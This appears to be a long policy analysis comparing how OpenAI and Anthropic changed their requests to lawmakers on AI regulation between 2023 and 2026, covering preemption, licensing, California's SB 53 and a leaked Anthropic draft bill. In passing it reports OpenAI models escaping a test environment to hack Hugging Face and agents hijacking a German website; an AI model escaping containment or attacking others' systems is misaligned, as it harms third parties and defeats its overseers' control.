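In the same submission, OpenAI asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, which Lehane called "a national security issue". The company had held much the same view for nearly two years and added the national security argument in 2025. Altman told Blackburn in 2023 that creators deserve control over how others use their work, but in his written answers a month later he also said that public policy should not restrict anyone's ability to learn from a work.

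In a footnote, the company acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress". This became awkward in December 2025, when Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that states would quote the footnote in court, because a company that stood to gain from the order had already conceded that a president could not preempt state laws alone. The concession has limited legal value, since judges decide what the Constitution allows without deferring to a company's lobbyists. The footnote is mildly favourable evidence about OpenAI, because it accurately told the White House that only Congress could grant the company's main request.

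In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for the first time in two years, for a hearing on how the US could beat China in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against regulation that would leave American AI "slowed down". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that when senators asked how requiring government approval before a model's release would affect the race, he said it would be "disastrous".

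Altman reversed his position on licensing. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could withhold or withdraw permission, and tests that a model had to pass before release, but in 2025 he rejected prior approval. On his original reasoning, the case for a licence should have become stronger by then, because he had proposed it only for systems more powerful than those of 2023, and models had since become more capable.

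On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat some companies as automatically meeting the state's requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A frontier developer would qualify by signing a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, or by making a safety agreement with a federal agency. Small developers would be exempt.

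OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. California would have kept its law, so this was not preemption, but the law would have done little on its own to constrain the company that proposed the change. The change would also have tied California's protections to decisions made elsewhere. The EU has since agreed to scale back its AI Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

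Lehane justified the idea mainly by citing the cost of duplicated rules and competition with China. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace firms with regulation. His more substantial argument was that federal testers have access to classified information and national security expertise that a state lacks. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024 and again in 2026.

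### 2026: "reverse federalism"

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page plan for a federal law. It proposed what OpenAI called reverse federalism, in which states would first settle on common safety rules and Congress would then adopt them for the whole country. OpenAI named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation.

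The plan proposed legal duties in place of the voluntary scheme of March 2025. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and pay for a yearly outside audit. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and companies that broke the rules would face penalties. OpenAI also wrote that liability law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors".

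OpenAI asked Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once this framework was in place. States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, energy and AI education. The proposal would bar states from going beyond federal rules on those frontier risks, but it would restrict them less than relief from 781 bills on every kind of AI.

Developers would also have to submit the most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skills to do it. The centre could recommend changes, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments", so a developer could still sell a model that got a poor result. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had skipped evaluation, which would give developers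 a commercial reason to cooperate.

A post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* also noted that it was unclear what should happen if tests by the government or the company suggested that a model was too dangerous to release.

The closest outside reading came from Khan (2026), who annotated the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She focused on what it would take to make the plan work rather than on OpenAI's motives. Her main worry was that lawmakers might override state rules before the federal ones could function. Congress can override state laws with one clause, but the tests for severe risks, the certified assessors and the measures of loss of control do not yet exist and will take years to build.

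OpenAI did say that preemption should come with a "comprehensive federal framework in place". That only partly answers Khan, because a framework can be adopted long before anyone can carry it out. A clause delaying preemption until CAISI was ready would answer Khan fully, but OpenAI did not propose one.

She also found that the plan depends on CAISI's budget, because an understaffed centre would miss its deadlines and developers would then be free to go ahead. The plan did not define important terms such as "severe risk", and it covered the liability principle in a single sentence. She suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team might be quicker and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI had in mind. She judged that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the safeguards meant to replace state law. Part of that is unavoidable,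 since nobody has yet worked out how to measure some of these risks, but OpenAI chose the deadline and the lack of a veto. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a scheme in which the government could block a release.

In July, Lehane (2026) made the limits of reverse federalism plainer in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States could act first, but he wanted their laws to mirror one another and warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would turn a common standard into a patchwork. He also warned against "mission creep", saying that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

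In late July, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but it did not trigger California's AI law, SB 53. On August 21, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity during development. No other major AI company had yet called for changes to the law.

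OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports another episode, in which the company's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. The definition fits that episode less well, because an agent can do this without touching anything confidential.

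By September 9 the company had broadened its wording. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed requiring developers to notify affected organisations when a model broke through their security and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. He also called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Until then, he said, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening by companies that make synthetic DNA.

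### The documents side by side

| Date | Document | Position | Justification | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Senate testimony and written answers | Government should license the most capable future models | Severe harm if AI goes wrong | A licensing agency, tests to pass before release, independent audits |
| August 2024 | Letter on SB 1047 | Frontier rules should be federal | National security and the American lead | Drop the California bill |
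| March 2025 | AI Action Plan submission | Federal testing should be voluntary | Competition with China | Override state AI laws and protect participants from liability under them |
| August 2025 | Letter to Newsom | State rules should defer to federal and EU ones | Duplication, competition with China | Treat signers of those schemes as compliant |
| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Duties should bind, but government should not block releases | Severe risks, AI that speeds up AI research | Required evaluations and audits, with state frontier rules overridden |
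| August 2026 | Proposal on SB 53 | State law should cover models in training | Gaps exposed by the Hugging Face attack | Monitoring and stronger security during development |
| September 2026 | Call for national rules | Binding rules are urgent and states should act meanwhile | A jump in capabilities | A federal law before Congress adjourns, and four California bills |

### Did the request ever change?

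Critics who say that OpenAI always wanted the same thing have a good case from August 2024 onwards. That month, the company argued that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. It asked for federal preemption in March 2025 and again in June 2026, first arguing that the states were holding back innovation, then that they had done useful work that Congress should take over.

The claim that OpenAI's requests stayed the same is wrong for 2023, when Altman asked for a licensing agency but did not ask for preemption to go with it. OpenAI sought relief from state legislation in both 2025 and 2026, but on very different terms. In 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from a very wide range of state bills. In 2026 it offered to accept binding duties in exchange for overriding a much narrower set.

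It is less clear whether OpenAI still wanted preemption in September. Lehane did not use the word in his post. He wrote that Congress could "ultimately codify" the states' common rules and that harmonising them "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and he referred readers to the June blueprint, which does call for preemption. The post is best read as neither repeating the request nor withdrawing it. Both a lobbyist seeking a federal ceiling and a state legislator seeking a stricter state bill could cite it.

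Support for the four California bills is better evidence that OpenAI's position changed. Lehane admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them in the past, though he didn't say which. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Eight weeks earlier, he had told states to stay out of highly technical reviews. He now wrote that OpenAI still preferred a federal requirement for such assessments, but that California could lead the way if Congress did not act. The two statements are just about compatible because the bill leaves the technical work to outside organisations, but the emphasis had clearly shifted.

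However, the endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them on the day of Lehane's post (Reuters) or the day before (The Next Web). Support at that stage can still influence the governor's decision on the remaining bills, but it cannot win over a hesitant legislator, and the company gives up no chance to amend the text by offering it.

The Next Web wrongly listed compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted from Congress. In Lehane's text, the "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" is a safeguard that OpenAI says it adopted for its own model Astra, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI has instead asked for the law to require the CAISI evaluation described in June and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend.

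In 2023 OpenAI asked for governments to have the power to stop a release. It rejected that idea in 2025 and left it out of its 2026 blueprint. In September Lehane moved partway back toward that request, writing that governments should set shared safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". He did not say who would enforce them. The pending FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but Lehane neither backed nor opposed the bill by name. If OpenAI endorsed that clause, it would return to something close to Altman's original position.

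OpenAI's request did change, though critics call it constant. The most important thing the company gave up was a government able to say no, and this gets less attention than it should.

### Has OpenAI "supported" SB 53?

In the same September post, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". Constantin, citing Politico, reported that the company had once opposed it. Both descriptions are partly inaccurate.

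The August 2025 letter doesn't name SB 53, and Lehane did not ask Newsom to veto anything, so under the coding rules described earlier, the letter takes no explicit position on the bill. But OpenAI did ask California to accept other commitments, which it had made or was about to make, in place of compliance with the state's own requirements. A company that supports a bill doesn't usually ask to satisfy it by other means. From the letter alone, it would be fairer to say that OpenAI sought a way around the bill than that it opposed it, and it would be wrong to say that OpenAI supported it.

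By June 2026 SB 53 had been law for more than eight months, and OpenAI was recommending it as a model for Congress. In August the company asked for a tougher version. Lehane's statement is true of 2026 but misleading about 2025, when the bill could still have failed and support would have mattered most. It would have been accurate to say that OpenAI "now supports" the bill. Lehane did admit that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills, but he was referring to the four California bills of 2026, not to SB 53.

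The same sentence in his post is better supported in the case of Illinois. OpenAI's blueprint named SB 315 as a foundation for federal law about five weeks before Governor Pritzker signed the bill.

### Why did OpenAI move?

Lehane attributed the new endorsements to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He pointed to Astra, and to research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. He also cited a warning from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". If AI is beginning to speed up its own development, a company may sensibly want rules that it thought premature a year earlier.

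Capabilities also rose between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI was moving toward asking for less regulation, so more capable models do not by themselves lead it to ask for more. Lehane told Axios in March 2025 that companies had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing the technology. That could have been an honest judgement that later events overturned, but OpenAI has not explained what it got wrong in 2025.

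The security incidents explain the August request much more directly. OpenAI made it within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and its definition of a reportable incident matched what had happened. The incidents don't explain why OpenAI had already accepted binding federal duties in June, unless the company knew by then about its agents' earlier misbehaviour. They also raise a question about OpenAI's commitment to disclosure because, according to Reuters, its officials had known about the German website for weeks and kept it quiet, at a time when the company was asking for laws on incident reporting. Still, the capabilities and incidents explanations overlap, since a model's ability to break out of its test environment and into another company's systems is itself a capability.

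Reuters also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do so has reason to want predictable rules and to reassure investors after a run of embarrassing incidents. So far, the only evidence that the share sale explains OpenAI's call for regulation is the timing, and the incidents alone would have given OpenAI a reason to make that call.

State laws best explain the June blueprint. When OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme in March 2025, none of the three state frontier laws existed. By June 2026 California and New York had passed theirs, and Illinois was close to passing its own. Binding federal duties modelled on those laws would now add less to OpenAI's existing obligations than they would have in 2025, while preemption would protect it from new rules in other states. Carmakers made a similar calculation in the 1960s, once several states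 began to write emissions rules. OpenAI's concern about safety may still be sincere, but the company would have had good reason to publish much the same plan without it.

The Next Web in effect accused OpenAI of regulatory capture over the September proposals, since large developers already do most of what OpenAI wants the law to require. Lehane answered that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not to start-ups. If Congress writes that limit into the law, the criticism becomes much weaker, though it would still apply to a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

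OpenAI has also been selective about which states it encourages. The state laws it has backed require companies to disclose, report and submit to audits. It said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. The Next Web concluded that the company's principle might be "which state rules, not whether", which fits the record since June 2026 better than the claim that OpenAI opposes state regulation.

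## Did Anthropic's draft federal bill match its public position?

Anthropic's draft bill differed from its public position on several important points. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The draft included that power but made it hard to use. It also left out the government supervision of outside testers that Amodei had described, and it would have overridden state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

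The draft was meant for a few lawmakers, unlike nearly everything in OpenAI's record, so it shows what Anthropic asked for when the company wasn't also addressing customers and critics.

### From transparency to blocking

Anthropic's first big test was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The company asked for amendments and then cautiously supported the amended version. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the company's letter as calling for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, California would have held developers responsible if they caused a catastrophe, rather than telling them which precautions to take. Anthropic argued that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out best practice.

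In December 2026, Amodei defended this approach as an attempt to get the strongest bill that could become law, in a long reply on X to a critic who had called the company inconsistent. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, carries the whole reply in translation. Amodei wrote that he concluded in 2024 that all the large AI companies hated the bill and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He said he spent hours a day on the text for several weeks, wrote most of the amendments letter, tried to soften the industry's opposition, and telephoned the governor to repeat the company's support. He also said one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

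That account leaves out Anthropic's argument in the letter that enforcement before any harm was the wrong approach at the time. Its request therefore reflected a view about good policy as well as a guess that a stricter bill would fail.

In 2025 Anthropic focused on transparency. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that when Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, Amodei argued in The New York Times for federal transparency rules instead. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, writing that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill therefore required little change from the company, although it stopped Anthropic and its competitors from quietly dropping those practices. Amodei now says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise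 so that at least one other large company would stay neutral.

Anthropic did not automatically support state laws. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, the company publicly raised concerns about it, including that its definitions were unclear. A year later, Amodei listed RAISE among the laws the company had helped pass.

The larger change came in June 2026 with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that detailed rules had been premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that a law written then might have required useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws.

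He proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above a certain amount of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers would be either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

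Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. Quartz (2026) reported that state AI rules would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the framework.

In 2024 Anthropic had wanted governments to punish harm after it happened. Now it wanted them to prevent harm in advance, and its request changed to match. The change ran against the company's most obvious commercial interest, since a government that can block models can block Anthropic's, but it had other interests at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares, was fighting in court the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, and wanted to shape a deal that Congress was already negotiating.

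In the December reply, Amodei wrote that nobody had pressed Anthropic to do this and that it was the first large AI company to support tests that could stop a release. The second claim does not account for Altman's request to the Senate in 2023.

### The draft beside the framework and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Its spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It is therefore fair to judge the draft against the company's June proposals.

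The other natural comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the legal research group LawAI. Trahan agreed partly because of what Mythos could do, and the same model influenced Amodei's essay.

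The fullest accounts of the leaked terms are *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | June essay and framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for blocking a model** | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Imminent catastrophic risk |
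| **Who can block it** | The government, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce |
| **Evaluators** | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Third parties that must meet standards |
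| **Power to set standards** | Evaluators work to set standards | None for Commerce, either for evaluators or for safe models | Standards for evaluators |
| **State law** | Stays unless Congress matches the framework's rigour | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden on similar subjects, without the ban on suspensions |

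Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also found it stronger in some ways, though weaker in others. But he judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would override so much state law.

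### Evaluators who certify themselves

The draft directly contradicts the June position on evaluators. Amodei had wanted the government either to test models itself or to authorise and inspect whoever did. Under the draft, an evaluator would only have to register with the Commerce Department and vouch for its own competence. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

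That rule on fees would stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but not from choosing a lenient evaluator. Suppose two registered firms offer to evaluate Tern's next model. One wants six weeks and access to the training records, and the other would spend four days reading whatever Tern sends. Tern could lawfully hire the second, and hire it again next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but a cursory evaluation is less likely to find one.

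Anthropic's fullest reply in October came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement and argues with it point by point. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states had an important role in setting standards for evaluators. State standards would be better than none, but they are an odd remedy from a company that had taken the FAA, a federal regulator, as its model.

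Cimino also said the draft left out Anthropic's newest ideas because they were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to put them into law. Those ideas appeared a month before the leak in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out embedded evaluators, but it doesn't explain the lack of government supervision, which Amodei had proposed three months earlier.

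### Standards that nobody could update

Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. State laws on the same subjects would no longer apply, so anyone who wanted stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said a bill preempting state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

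Amodei had already given a good argument against this design in a footnote to the June essay. He wrote that when Anthropic sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He added that a company can revise its own policy, but legislation is much harder to change. This could be a reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but then an agency would need the authority to write and revise them, which the draft withheld.

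In the same essay, Amodei wanted policies that would allow a faster response as new dangers appeared. His co-founder Jack Clark has said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might arrive in 2027. A company that believes this has more reason than most to avoid a law that only Congress can update. Anthropic's draft would have been such a law, so it contradicted the company's public position on this point too.

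An expiry date would partly fix the problem. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to decide whether the federal rules had worked.

### How much harm before the government can act?

The harm threshold fell short of the June position but did not flatly contradict it. Amodei had written of "unacceptable risks", a term that a bill's drafters have to define. Cimino said the draft's threshold came directly from California law, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

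In SB 53, the California figures help define the dangers that a developer has to plan for and report on, so a high threshold mostly limits paperwork. The draft federal bill would use the same figures to limit when the government can stop a model. If an evaluator found that Tern's model could shut down a hospital network, probably killing 20 people and causing $400 million in damage, Commerce would have no grounds to ask a court to block the model.

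The requirement that the risk be imminent could matter even more than the figures. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such damage would far exceed the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a danger six months away was not imminent. The attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, would not have come close to either figure. Mowshowitz accepted that thresholds had always been a compromise, but argued that this attack had strengthened the case for lower ones.

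The FRONTIER Act also limits suspensions to imminent risks, so on this point Anthropic asked for no less than Congress was already considering. Both bills are weaker than the June essay, which treated failure to meet high safety standards as sufficient reason to block or withdraw a model. Amodei had also listed automated AI research among the risks that could justify blocking a model. Anthropic's draft addresses that risk elsewhere but does not include it in the grounds for blocking.

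### Does a court make a regulator weaker or stricter?

To block a model under the draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that nothing in it required the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

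A role for the courts is compatible with what Anthropic had said in public. In June Amodei wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and judicial review is an obvious one. He soon had another reason to want it. Within days of his essay, the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody found a way around their safeguards, and the company shut down access to both, as Techdirt reported. Anthropic responded that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent process. The export controls did not prompt its request for protection from arbitrary decisions, which came earlier, although its dispute with the Pentagon had already begun by then.

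In December Amodei defended court review on more general grounds. He wrote that agencies with arbitrary power over releases often follow no disciplined procedure and so may be more lenient, while agencies that have to justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter and more rigorous in practice. A law that grants arbitrary power could therefore sound tough but turn out to be weak. He gave no examples, but the argument is plausible, because an official who can approve or block a model without giving reasons can also favour a company with friends in the White House.

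A demanding court can make a regulator more careful, but it can also discourage it from acting. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of a US ban on asbestos because the Environmental Protection Agency had not justified it well enough. The agency did not complete another ban under the same power until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016. It is hard to know in advance which effect would dominate for AI, and Anthropic and its critics could disagree about this in good faith.

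Much of the dispute is about timing. Cimino compared the draft with how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the other side. For frontier models, where a mistake might be impossible to undo, he wanted officials to take the model down first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. Officials would still have to give reasons, which was Amodei's main concern. The developer would lose sales while the judge decided, but the public would not be exposed to the risk during that time, as it would be under the draft.

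Amodei's argument also does not justify this form of review. Making an agency explain itself may improve its decisions, but telling a court to weigh only the harms of blocking a model does not improve anyone's decisions. The draft reversed the burden of proof that his comparison with aviation implied. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before a new design can carry passengers, whereas under the draft the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Cimino said that the bar must not be so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed", but the draft as written risked setting it that high.

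Calvin went further, saying the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. His claim is more convincing for the states than for the federal government. Stanciuc reported that no other agency or official could suspend a model, while Cimino said the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. If Cimino is right, the federal government could still do what it did to Fable 5 in June, but a state court worried about a catastrophe could not.

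### Preemption

The draft would have overridden state laws including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei has called the Illinois law the strongest in the country and said that Anthropic played a key part in passing it. Governor Pritzker signed it three months before the leak.

Asking Congress to replace a state law that Anthropic had just supported isn't necessarily inconsistent. The June framework allowed for it if the federal law was at least as rigorous as the framework, and Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not contain one. He was right by Anthropic's own measure, because the draft, with self-certified evaluators and no power to set standards, was less rigorous than the framework.

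Anthropic's draft also went further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that the draft's wording was "not precise enough". He pointed out that the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and that ambiguities would be settled in the states' favour, but he promised to revise it. In December Amodei conceded without qualification that the preemption was too broad.

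He also said that Anthropic would support federal preemption mainly as a floor. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, had likewise described the company's late-November proposals as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". That position is stricter than the one in June, under which a strong enough federal law could have ended state rules.

Anthropic's position on preemption moved towards its critics between June and December, though Amodei presented it as part of a consistent record. The change may show that the company had listened. The new position also became easier to argue for in November, when the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and the prospects for a stricter bill improved.

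### Did Anthropic ask for the same thing everywhere?

Amodei insisted in December that the draft bill matched Anthropic's public position. He wrote that the company's advocacy in every setting matches its frameworks and blog posts.

By his account, several congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal language, and he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious and not just posturing. The text was meant to be one piece of a long process, not a complete proposal or even a first draft of one. He admitted that the work was hasty, that the text looked too much like a finished bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read it because it was not a major push to pass a law. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

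He hadn't read the draft, so he is less likely to have knowingly said one thing in public and another in private. But he also could not have known whether the draft matched his public position. His claim may be true of what he intended, but his own concession on preemption shows that it is false of the text lawmakers received. He did not address the self-certified evaluators or the missing power to set standards, where the draft departed most clearly from his essay.

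Anthropic's description of the draft also changed. In October its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Days later, Cimino said that parts of it could be improved. By December, Amodei was describing it as a quick attempt that was not even an opening offer, something a lawmaker who received the text in September had no way of knowing.

Mowshowitz argued that when a company circulates a bill, it tells Congress what it is asking for, even if it would like more. Anthropic's reputation for caution makes this worse, because legislators may treat its draft as the most that a reasonable company could accept. Cimino's best answer was that some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law that failed to limit regulation. That could justify some preemption, but it is a weaker defence of the blocking clause. The FRONTIER Act gave the Secretary of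 Commerce a more direct power to stop a model and still had sponsors from both parties, although it had not yet left committee.

Critics also disagreed with Amodei about motive. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, and that it had written the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz thought the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Amodei granted that Anthropic was not free of bias, but asked critics not to dismiss its arguments reflexively. He said building and releasing models had taught the company how a rule would work in practice.

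If the five disputed clauses were careless mistakes made in a hurry, some should have favoured the regulator. All five favoured the developer, which suggests self-protection. But critics were looking for clauses that favoured the developer, and the same draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape. The text is consistent with a company that was willing to accept burdensome duties but did not want to give the government much discretion over it.

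The rest of Anthropic's record partly supports Amodei. He said that the company had resisted several attempts at sweeping federal preemption, paid for political opposition to Leading the Future, and pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Those efforts are hard to explain if the company only wanted weak rules. But much of this work took place in private, and the account of it comes from Amodei himself.

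Anthropic has since set out more specific commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He said it should also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and pace frontier development. According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to its own work. A week later, Amodei promised that the company would support state and federal bills, or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit these proposals. He was unsure whether it would draft legislation again. Even without another leaked draft, readers can compare Anthropic's letters on 2027 bills with these proposals.

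## What became of companies' promises of openness?

Meta and OpenAI both promised openness, later closed their best models, and have since released weaker ones that anyone can download. Of their requests to governments, the one that most clearly stayed the same was for the freedom to train on other people's data, which both companies asked for before, during and after the closed period. Anthropic never promised to give its models away.

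### Four meanings of "open"

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, promises to be open. It could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What Tern would share | What outsiders still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Papers explaining how it built the model | Run the model |
| Open source code | The programs that train and run the model | Recreate the model without the data and computing power |
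| Open weights | The trained parameters, for anyone to download and modify | Find out what the model learned from |
| Openness to scrutiny | Access for outside evaluators to models, records and staff | Use or change the model themselves |

Under programmers' strict definition of open source, anyone may read the code, change it and share it for any purpose. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI. It requires the code, the weights and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta called its Llama models open source, but it did not disclose their data in that detail, and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Many people therefore argue that Llama is not open source, as Fortune (2025) noted.

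Open weights matter most to lawmakers because a developer can't take them back. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it. Yet a company that releases weights isn't necessarily easier to oversee. It might let nobody examine its unreleased models, while a rival that keeps its weights private might let evaluators read its training records.

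Because "open" has four meanings, a company can nearly always claim that it hasn't changed. If Tern stops publishing research and later gives away a small model, it can truthfully call itself open throughout. According to an account by the journalist Karen Hao that Wilfley and colleagues cite, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever went further and redefined openness as openness in spirit. No release decision could conflict with that definition.

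### Meta: open, careful, then open again

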